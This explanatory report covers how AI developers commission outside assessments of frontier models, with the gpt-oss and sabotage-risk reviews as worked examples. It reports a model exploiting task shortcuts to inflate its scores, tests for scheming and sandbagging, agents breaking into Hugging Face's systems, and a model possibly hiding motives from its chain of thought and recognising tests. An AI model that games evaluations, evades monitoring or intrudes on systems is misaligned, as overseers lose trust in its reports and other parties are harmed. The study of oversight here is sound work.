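# Why AI developers commission third-party assessments of frontier models, and how their aims shape the assessments

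## What is a third-party assessment of a frontier model?

A third-party assessment of an AI model is an examination by an organisation outside the company that built it. The assessor may look at the model itself, the protections around it or the way the developer works, and then makes a judgment about a claim or a risk. One assessor might measure how much a model knows about handling viruses. Another might only read the developer's own test results and judge whether they support the developer's conclusion. OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in late 2026 that companies still do much of the testing themselves.

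Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can lose the label as better ones appear. The paper defines the class by ability rather than by the computing power used in training, because ability bears more directly on the harm a model could do. Because frontier models are new, they are also the models people understand least.

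### What the developer tests first

Third-party assessments add to the testing that a developer already does under its own safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. For each dangerous ability, the developer sets one or more capability thresholds, levels at which it must have stronger safeguards in place. Safeguards are protections around a model, such as refusal training, filters and monitors.

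The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual process in two stages. The developer first checks whether the model has crossed the threshold for a dangerous ability. If so, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they hold, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

OpenAI went through both stages with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that internal tests and expert assessments had left the company unable to rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its framework. That was enough for OpenAI to treat Astra as Critical without proof that it had reached that level. The second stage ended when OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, with tighter limits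 on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at the Critical threshold.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran tests against it and made the final judgment at both stages, as developers normally do. An outside assessor can join at either stage. In the first, it might check whether a set of questions about laboratory work measures the skill whose absence holds back a would-be weapon-maker. In the second, it might attack the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum states that outside work complements internal testing and does not replace it.

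### The main assessors

Few organisations can do this work. The head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, put the number at a few dozen worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A handful of them appear repeatedly in the reports that developers publish.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests how well models work on their own. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests models for knowledge and skills relevant to biological weapons. Irregular is a security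 company that OpenAI lists among its outside partners for cyber tests. In these tests, a model typically has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Transluce, a non-profit research group, agreed in November 2026 to look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its trained models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

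The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that also assess frontier models. The UK institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests for misuse, effects on society and models' ability to act without supervision. It also tests safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two bodies with work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse that led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. "Commission" is a slightly awkward word for this arrangement. The developer gives them access, but the UK institute's stated mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety, and a developer's launch is only one occasion for that work.

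### Assessment, evaluation, red teaming and audit

People in the field often use "evaluation" and "assessment" interchangeably. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) usefully distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is the broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim. That evidence can include documents and interviews as well as scores.

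In METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the initial score and the estimate after human review were far apart. The scoring software could by itself produce the first estimate, a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but people had to decide whether to believe it. Human reviewers found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts, without doing the work the task was meant to measure. Discounting those runs lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

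Six months earlier, OpenAI had used the terms more loosely, describing third-party assessments as a kind of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly, to cover any analysis of a system or the organisation that runs it. The term in a report's title is therefore a poor guide to what the assessor did.

Red teaming, or adversarial testing, is an attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail by using an attacker's tricks, such as false pretexts, role-play, or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI distinguishes it from third-party assessment and says its purpose is to stress-test particular safeguards and supply material for later evaluations. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages in total, worked on GPT-4o before launch, and it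 lists its third-party assessors separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* uses the term more broadly, for experts who probe what a model can do as well as what its safeguards stop. In both senses, red teaming produces a record of attempts, and it becomes an assessment when someone uses that record to judge how well the safeguards hold.

Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. A compliance audit checks only whether a developer did what a law, a code or its own safety framework requires. Measuring a model's biological knowledge, however carefully, doesn't show whether the company followed its own framework when it decided to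 release the model. The Frontier Model Forum left audits and regulatory compliance out of its August 2025 report on third-party assessments.

In its first year, the UK institute described independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Even a good assessment does not certify a model as safe, and the institute wrote that the science was too young for evaluations to do so.

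### One commission from start to end

In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. SecureBio's report on the model, together with the general terms that each organization has published, shows how a commissioned assessment works.

A third-party assessment begins with the choice of an assessor, which depends mostly on the risk being assessed. OpenAI wanted evidence about biology, and SecureBio has its own biology tests, with human experts' scores to compare with a model's.

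Much of an assessment's method depends on the claim it tests. OpenAI's playbook sorts these claims into three kinds: that a model has or lacks an ability, that a safeguard withstands a certain attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. Finding out the most a model can do requires elicitation, the effort to draw out its strongest performance, which costs money. In one cyber test by the UK institute, a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could work through raised performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising when the budget ran out. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 mainly tested the model's ability, but also its willingness to answer high-risk questions. Other agreements define the question more precisely. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a November 2026 agreement for Apollo Research to assess four written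 claims. The first is that training gave OpenAI's models no incentive for subversion.

The assessor signs a non-disclosure agreement before either side shares any confidential material. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, even the terms of the agreement are confidential. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the result.

OpenAI then gives the assessor access to the model. From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, which are saved versions of a model still in development. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological requests. The checkpoints were still trained to refuse, however, and on one set of tasks they refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about their skill. For a later model, SecureBio also had a version without these trained refusals. Developers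 call this a helpful-only model, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls it "railfree". On one task in that assessment, the railfree version set a new high score, while the version meant for launch refused to attempt the task. With access to the launch version alone, SecureBio would have had no score to report for that task.

The testing combined fixed question sets, longer tasks in which the model used software tools, and open conversation. Three of SecureBio's scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints by hand. SecureBio did not test systematically whether a determined user could get around the model's refusals, so it says in its report that it is unsure whether the safeguards would stop such a user.

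The developer sees the report before the public does. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, citing confidentiality and factual accuracy. SecureBio's own rules allow a developer to identify confidential business information for removal, but not to remove a result because it is unfavourable. These positions are compatible as long as both sides agree on what is confidential. If they disagree, OpenAI would make the final decision under the terms in one of its published excerpts, which require its written approval before any publication.

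The last step is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Developers usually summarize the outside findings there in their own words, and NPR found that there can be little detail about how the results were reached. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the system card to prevent its findings from being taken out of context. Developers can also revise a system card after launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later, adding, among other things, that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

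The timing in this example was typical. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recounts that outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents.

### Developer, assessor and reader

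The developer and the assessor sign the contract, but readers of a published assessment rely on it without being able to check it. Brundage and colleagues have in mind users, policymakers, investors and insurers. These readers share only some of the developer's and the assessor's interests.

SecureBio noticed that GPT-5.5 sometimes gave a refusal followed by part of the answer. OpenAI can repair this defect before launch, which gives it a good reason to pay for the test. A policymaker would rather know whether OpenAI did repair it, which a report on pre-release checkpoints cannot establish. Insurers need standardised figures they can compare across companies. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that, without technical standards, different assessors' results are hard to compare.

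Assessors have their own interest in keeping their tests usable for the next model. SecureBio withholds the answers to its private questions from developers and reports only summary statistics, so that no company can tune a model to specific questions. The UK institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that developers can't fully check a bad result and have to take some of it on trust, as readers have to do when a result is good.

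### Tests that nobody commissioned

Most third-party assessments of frontier AI are not commissioned. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders work from public information and products anyone can use, and need no developer's permission to begin or to publish. Another of OpenAI's contract excerpts makes a similar allowance for outsiders who have signed an agreement. Their results in a non-commercial research publication are not confidential if OpenAI has approved them in writing or if they come from a version already on general release.

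Testers with ordinary accounts have limited access. They can test a model only with its safeguards in place, so a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done without them. Their results arrive after launch, too late to inform the decision to release. They also can't test models that the developer uses only internally, a limit that Brundage and colleagues expect to matter more as companies keep some dangerous systems to themselves.

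Some work falls between the two. The UK institute tests models both before and after release, partly to see how they perform in ordinary use. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations. It found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%.

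## Which aims do developers state, and how do they differ?

In blog posts, safety frameworks and survey answers, developers explain why they commission outside assessments, but they don't share a common set of terms for their aims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, comes closest to a shared list in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practices that its member companies use or have considered.

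### The Frontier Model Forum's three functions

The Forum describes three functions of outside assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check whether the developer ran its own tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they examine the same safety claims with different methods. They may choose their own tests, which makes the assessment open-ended, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. Supplementation gives the developer expertise or staff it lacks, for example when it needs a test in a specialised field or has more testing than its team can manage.

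Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of the threshold for autonomous AI research. Rerunning the developer's tests would show whether the score is right. A robustness assessment might use harder or more realistic tasks, and could place the model above the threshold even if the original score was accurate. A developer without a good test of research ability has no score to check and needs help building a test.

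The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching an assessment's function to the risk. Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from its thresholds, while a model near or past a threshold might also benefit from robustness work. But the developer's own tests determine how far from a threshold the model appears to be. A developer whose tests understate the model's ability would choose the lighter check, and would then depend on the reviewers to notice that the tests were too weak.

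According to the report, Forum members "often differ in objectives" for third-party assessment, but it doesn't identify each company's objectives. The inclusion of a practice in the report also doesn't show that any member has adopted it. The three functions don't include legal compliance, but the report doesn't cover that subject, so the omission isn't evidence that members don't care about it.

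### How OpenAI divides its outside work

In November 2025, OpenAI sorted its third-party work into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts. These three forms only partly match the Forum's three functions, because the Forum sorts assessments by purpose and OpenAI sorts them by what the third parties do.

Independent evaluations are the easiest to match to the Forum's terms. OpenAI describes them as open-ended tests in which outside teams apply their own methods, which is what the Forum means by robustness. For GPT-5, they covered scheming, deception, offensive hacking, planning laboratory work and working unsupervised for long periods. The match is incomplete because the Forum also counts adversarial testing as robustness work, while OpenAI treats red teaming as a separate activity.

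A methodology review is one kind of confirmation. The Forum lists two others: replication, in which the assessor reruns the developer's tests, and holistic review, in which the assessor examines the whole argument from test results to safety conclusion. OpenAI's forms of assessment include neither. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, because few outside organisations had the equipment and skill to repeat its retraining experiments. The choice was therefore partly practical, and OpenAI might have preferred new experiments if someone had been able to run them.

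Expert probing fits all three functions to some degree. OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on GPT-5 and score how much the model would help a novice. The specialists supplied expertise, which suggests supplementation. They also chose what to test, as in an open-ended assessment, and OpenAI used their scores to check its claims about novices. OpenAI describes both expert probing and independent evaluations as supplementing its own tests, so its wording doesn't establish which function expert probing serves. It also may not use the word in the Forum's sense.

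OpenAI gives its reasons separately from the three forms of assessment. It wants to validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and avoid just confirming its own beliefs. These reasons correspond fairly well to confirmation and robustness. It also wants to increase transparency and build trust in its testing. The Forum says an assessment may build confidence in safety claims, but does not treat this as a separate function.

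### Promises, incidents and trust

Confirmation, robustness and supplementation all improve the developer's knowledge of its model. A full list would also include three aims that mainly concern people outside the company: keeping a promise or obeying a law, explaining an incident, and earning trust.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok, called xAI in most sources) signed a voluntary White House document. NPR reported that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The pledge gives these companies a reason to commission an assessment even if they expect to learn nothing from it. Laws can also give companies such a reason. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's graded comparison of nine developers, reports that an Illinois law will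 require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

Third-party assessments can also examine what happened in an incident and why. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside evaluators investigated, and ITPro notes that OpenAI later cited the investigation as part of its record of third-party work. Neither the Forum's list nor OpenAI's list of November 2025 clearly covers this kind of investigation.

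Anthropic gave trust as its main reason for METR's review, published in November 2026, of how quickly the company's AI development was accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that most of the relevant research happens inside the companies, so outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge its pace, and that METR's work gave the public an independent view. Anthropic already held the internal data that METR used, and McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, so the public probably learned more from the review than Anthropic did. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, which is a real drawback in a review meant to build trust.

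A single programme can have several aims. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. The passages that ITPro quotes give three reasons: to show people more clearly how AI companies manage risk, to uncover failures that OpenAI may not have anticipated, and to support its commitments under the White House document. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, added a fourth when she described the organisations' access as important for assessing safety claims.

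These reasons don't apply equally to each assessor. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In Goodfire's part of the programme, helping OpenAI find and fix problems therefore seems to matter more than informing the public, even though OpenAI's announcement mentions the public first.

### What each developer promises and commissions

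Developers promise outside work in their safety frameworks and report what was done in their system cards (which some companies call model cards), and the reported work can differ a good deal from what was promised.

Many of the promises are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, examined the frameworks of twelve companies. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. A developer that promises to consult outside assessors "as appropriate" can skip an assessment without breaking its promise.

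Anthropic's framework is the most specific about outside checks, judging by comments from the Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers. They credited it with third-party checks on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures and external reviews of its risk reports, which are written arguments about how much risk its models pose. OpenAI's promises are harder to describe because the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

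The table lists the reviewers' remarks on outside checks alongside the testing each developer reported. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its evidence covers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not GPT-6 Astra.

| Developer and model | Outside checks in the safety framework | Assessors before release, and their subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Third-party checks on procedure; external reviews of risk reports | UK AI Security Institute: cyber ability, signs of misalignment |
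| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Framework under revision since August 2026 | Apollo Research: scheming and deliberate underperformance; SecureBio: biology; Irregular: cyber; CAISI: biology and cyber; UK AI Security Institute: cyber |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reviewers found no audit mechanism | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis: between them, weapons of mass destruction, cyber, loss of control and manipulation |
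| Meta, Muse Spark | Reviewers advised Meta to add an audit mechanism | Apollo Research: deception and loss of control; Irregular: cyber; Scale AI and Handshake AI: resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks; Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design: biosecurity |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Reviewers found no audit or oversight body | None named in the model card |

Microsoft and Amazon are missing because the Institute did not grade them. Both have published frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues scored, but NPR did not name either company as a signatory of the White House pledge.

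Most of the work in the table is direct testing of models. The Institute also looked for independent reviews of each developer's own safety evaluations, which the Forum would call confirmation, and found no mention of one for any of the nine models it examined. Developers may still want their own tests checked. Anthropic's framework, for example, attaches outside review to its risk reports, so a reader who looks only at the system card for Opus 4.7 could miss it. Meta's biosecurity contractors helped with "the interpretation and validation of evaluation results", according to the Institute's notes on external testing. That sounds at least partly like confirmation, even though the Institute found no independent review for Meta.

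Supplementation is also easy to miss because a developer can run a test that outsiders helped to build and report the result as its own. The Institute's list of internal evaluations includes a biological design test that Anthropic ran in partnership with Dyno Therapeutics, laboratory questions from Gryphon Scientific that OpenAI used, and 50 hacking challenges that Google DeepMind developed with a third party. None of these three partners appears in the Institute's account of external testing for the same models. The table lists only one assessor for Anthropic, and therefore understates how much outside expertise went into testing Opus 4.7.

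### Inferring an aim from an engagement's design

When a developer gives no reason for an assessment, its design can still narrow down the possible aims. For example, one agreement gives Apollo Research four written claims to assess at OpenAI. According to the announcement, as quoted by Zvi, the first assessments complement OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Apollo can confirm or undermine the four claims. It may also come across other problems, but a developer would not choose this design mainly to find them.

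The timing of an assessment also limits which aims it could have served. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 after the company had put the model into broad internal use. Their results could inform the decision to release the model, but not the earlier decision to let staff use it. Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use, so they could have informed both decisions, though the timing doesn't show whether Meta arranged them for that purpose.

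Rules on publication can also indicate a developer's aims. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time to fix findings before publication. That term makes sense if OpenAI expects assessors to find faults it can repair, but it would also suit a company that wanted to soften bad news by announcing the repair at the same time, so the term alone isn't enough to establish OpenAI's aim.

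An assessment's design shows which aims it could serve, but the developer may have cared about only one of them. METR reviewed Anthropic's pace of development while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well have found the review useful. The timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic commissioned it for them. McCandlish wrote that the process began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating.

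A developer's aims are also harder to infer from an assessment when the assessor is a government body. The UK AI Security Institute is the only outside assessor listed for Opus 4.7, and its decision to examine cyber ability and misalignment may reflect British priorities as much as Anthropic's.

Omissions from a developer's statements are even weaker evidence of its aims. Zvi observed that OpenAI cited the White House document to justify its embedded programme but did not mention an earlier pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". He took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger promise, though he hoped he was wrong.

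The terms of OpenAI's programme show a gap between the programme and the company's pledge, and they are better evidence of that gap than the omission from its announcement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The gap could be due to reluctance, security concerns or haste.

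Missing entries in a system card are just as ambiguous. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before it released its model GLM-5, but its answer left the reason unclear. Z.ai may have thought such tests useless or too expensive, or may have failed to find a suitable assessor. It is uncertain whether xAI commissioned any outside testing of Grok 4.1, because the model card names no assessor and xAI did not answer the Institute's survey.

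OpenAI told the Institute that some assessors don't want their full findings published, and gave certain tests by the British and American government bodies as examples. A brief summary in a system card may therefore reflect the assessor's wishes rather than the developer's.

### How independent ratings score the commitments

Two ratings allow a rough comparison of the seven developers. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of each framework, against 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it fulfils to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones. Their risk governance category includes audits, along with decision-making, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

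The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies using public documents and survey answers. The most relevant grade here, for risk assessment, is based on six indicators. Three concern the developer's own testing, and three concern the role of outsiders: independent review of the developer's evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties, which are rewards for people who find flaws. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators.

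| Developer | Framework, overall (Stelling and colleagues) | Risk governance (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety framework (Future of Life Institute) | Risk assessment (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not graded | Not graded |
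| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | D- |

None of these columns measures outside assessment separately, so a C+ is not a grade for a developer's external testing alone. The percentages also come from a deliberately demanding standard. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would still score only 54% overall. It would score 75% in risk governance, where the median is 20%, so most companies could promise much more by copying their competitors.

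Google DeepMind has the lowest governance score of the seven developers and shares the highest risk assessment grade. These results are compatible because Google DeepMind reports extensive internal tests and several outside testers, but its framework relies heavily on discretionary wording. A developer can evidently commission outside work without committing to it, and is then free to stop. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework but clearly lower on risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences between ratings to their own focus on explicit commitments.

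The framework scores are also dated. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. A more basic problem is that their method gives companies credit for making a commitment but can't measure its quality. A company could earn credit for promising a third-party audit and then choose an auditor with too little expertise or independence to be very useful. It could also break the promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

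## How does an assessment confirm a developer's claim?

A confirmatory assessment starts from work the developer has already done. The Frontier Model Forum's three methods for this are replication, methodology review and holistic review, and each can miss mistakes that another would catch.

### Running the tests again

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 biology questions, sets the capability threshold at 60 correct answers and reports a score of 57. To replicate that result, an assessor needs the same or nearly the same version of the model, along with the exact prompts, settings and scoring rules. The assessor then asks the questions again, marks the answers and compares the two scores. Repeating every test is expensive, so, according to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors more often replicate results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold.

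A rerun can expose a bug in the testing software, a biased scoring rule, or a score that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. But models don't give the same answers every time. If the model had a 57% chance of answering each question correctly, its score would typically vary by about 5 points from one run to the next. A second score of 61 would be above the threshold, but it wouldn't mean the developer had made a mistake. The assessor would need many runs to tell whether the model's average score was above the threshold.

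Replicating a result won't reveal that the test was badly chosen. For example, if the questions cover textbook knowledge but would-be weapon-makers mainly lack laboratory skill, a rerun will reproduce a score that has little bearing on the danger. Replication is also sometimes impossible, because the developer can't safely share the techniques or infrastructure behind the original result.

### Checking what the tests measure

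In a methodology review, the assessor studies the design of the tests without running them. The developer has to provide the test specifications, scoring rules and statistical methods, and explain why it thinks a high score would signal danger. The assessor needs to understand both the subject and the science of testing. A security expert might notice that a hacking exercise rewards puzzle-solving more than the skills of a real attacker, or that a test is so hard that a model could become dangerous while still scoring near zero.

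The Frontier Model Forum considers these reviews most valuable while the developer can still change the design. Reviewers who only read about a test can't catch a fault that appears when the software runs.

### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI asked for a methodology review before it released gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI noted in the model card that it could not add safeguards to this downloadable model or withdraw it after release, even if attackers retrained it. Its researchers therefore tried the attack themselves through "malicious fine-tuning", training the model further to stop it refusing and to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. They wanted to know whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to "High" capability, the level below Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

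*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) claimed that an attacker would gain little. On biology tests, the retrained model matched or marginally outperformed the best existing downloadable models. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this helped it decide to go ahead.

Since few outsiders could have repeated the retraining, METR (2025) and the other reviewers worked from documents. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the tests. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The first results and transcripts they received came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had tried the method. This timing suited a methodology review because OpenAI could still change the experiment before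 running it on gpt-oss.

OpenAI kept the scope narrow. Reviewers could recommend better elicitation or additional tests, but only if the recommendation concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI's definition of an attacker left out, for example, a biology start-up that did major retraining and then published the improved model for others to build on.

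METR made 17 recommendations and classified six of them as urgent. OpenAI's responses to those six were as follows.

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the robustness of results on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols | Reran all models on a corrected version, because an earlier one had overestimated performance |
| Retrain the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which another model, o3, had deliberately inserted errors |
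| Show how biology and cyber scores rise with more computing power at test time | Published this for one test |
| State the attacker's computing power, expertise and access to data | Defined the attacker in the paper |
| Separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability | Published results for a version retrained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" capability, and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

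ProtocolQA received this attention because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. An error in that test could therefore have changed whether OpenAI classified a later model as High.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight and considered another, the request for criteria, partially addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI accepted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. It also declined a low-priority suggestion for a safeguard. The reason may be a change of scope, since an earlier version of its guidelines had included safeguards in the review. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for each recommendation it declined.

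METR could judge whether OpenAI had tested the model well, but not how close the results came to a High classification, which was the main weakness of the review. When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI first said that it classifies models through a holistic process that weighs test results, threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose them or explain why it chose them.

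Before METR published its account of the review, OpenAI requested one material change. METR's passage on the missing criteria had compared the published paper with the earlier draft. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some of the evidence about the missing criteria, the one urgent point that remained unresolved.

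The review improved OpenAI's experiment, and METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six urgent recommendations. METR did not judge whether gpt-oss was safe to release, and OpenAI had not asked it to.

### Following the whole argument

In a holistic review, the assessor judges the developer's conclusion. The assessor receives the developer's claims, the evidence for each, the assumptions behind them and the rule for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and then checks every step of the reasoning. If a developer infers that its model isn't deceptive because it found no sign of deception, the assessor asks whether the search would have detected any. Other common flaws that the Frontier Model Forum lists are circular arguments, selective use of evidence and underestimating an attacker's abilities.

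A document review covers the safeguards the developer intended to build, which may differ from those it is running. Two competent reviewers may also disagree about how strong an argument is.

METR has used this method on Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In the 2025 and March 2026 reviews, it assessed whether Anthropic had presented enough information for each major claim, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed with the claim. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would probably change the report's main conclusion, and METR raised none in either review.

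### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated the risk of sabotage by two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a flaw in important code or corrupt its successors' training data. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for requirements that its safety framework might later impose. It concluded that the risk was very low, though not fully negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

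For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its tests for misalignment, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its next autonomy threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them instead of giving them up, which would make the chain of thought poor evidence of what the model is doing.

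Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have found the mistake alone because it had no access to the training records, but Anthropic might not have looked again if METR had not asked.

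METR tried to check the answers independently by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could also contact other staff. It had interviewed only one person when it published the review, and that person's account did not differ substantially from the company's. Anthropic's argument relied partly on the similarity between Opus 4 and earlier models, but METR could not directly verify the company's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4.

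METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection concerned the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because hiding a bad motive may not be complex. A model might learn through training to leave such a motive out of its reasoning, and to recognise tests, without ever planning to deceive. Anthropic's monitoring and tests could then find nothing wrong even if the model had a bad motive. METR still thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

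The review's objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft to 3 significant and 9 minor in the published version, after Anthropic revised its report to address many of them. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power. METR examined the redactions too and confirmed, as readers could not have done themselves, that they were small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance.

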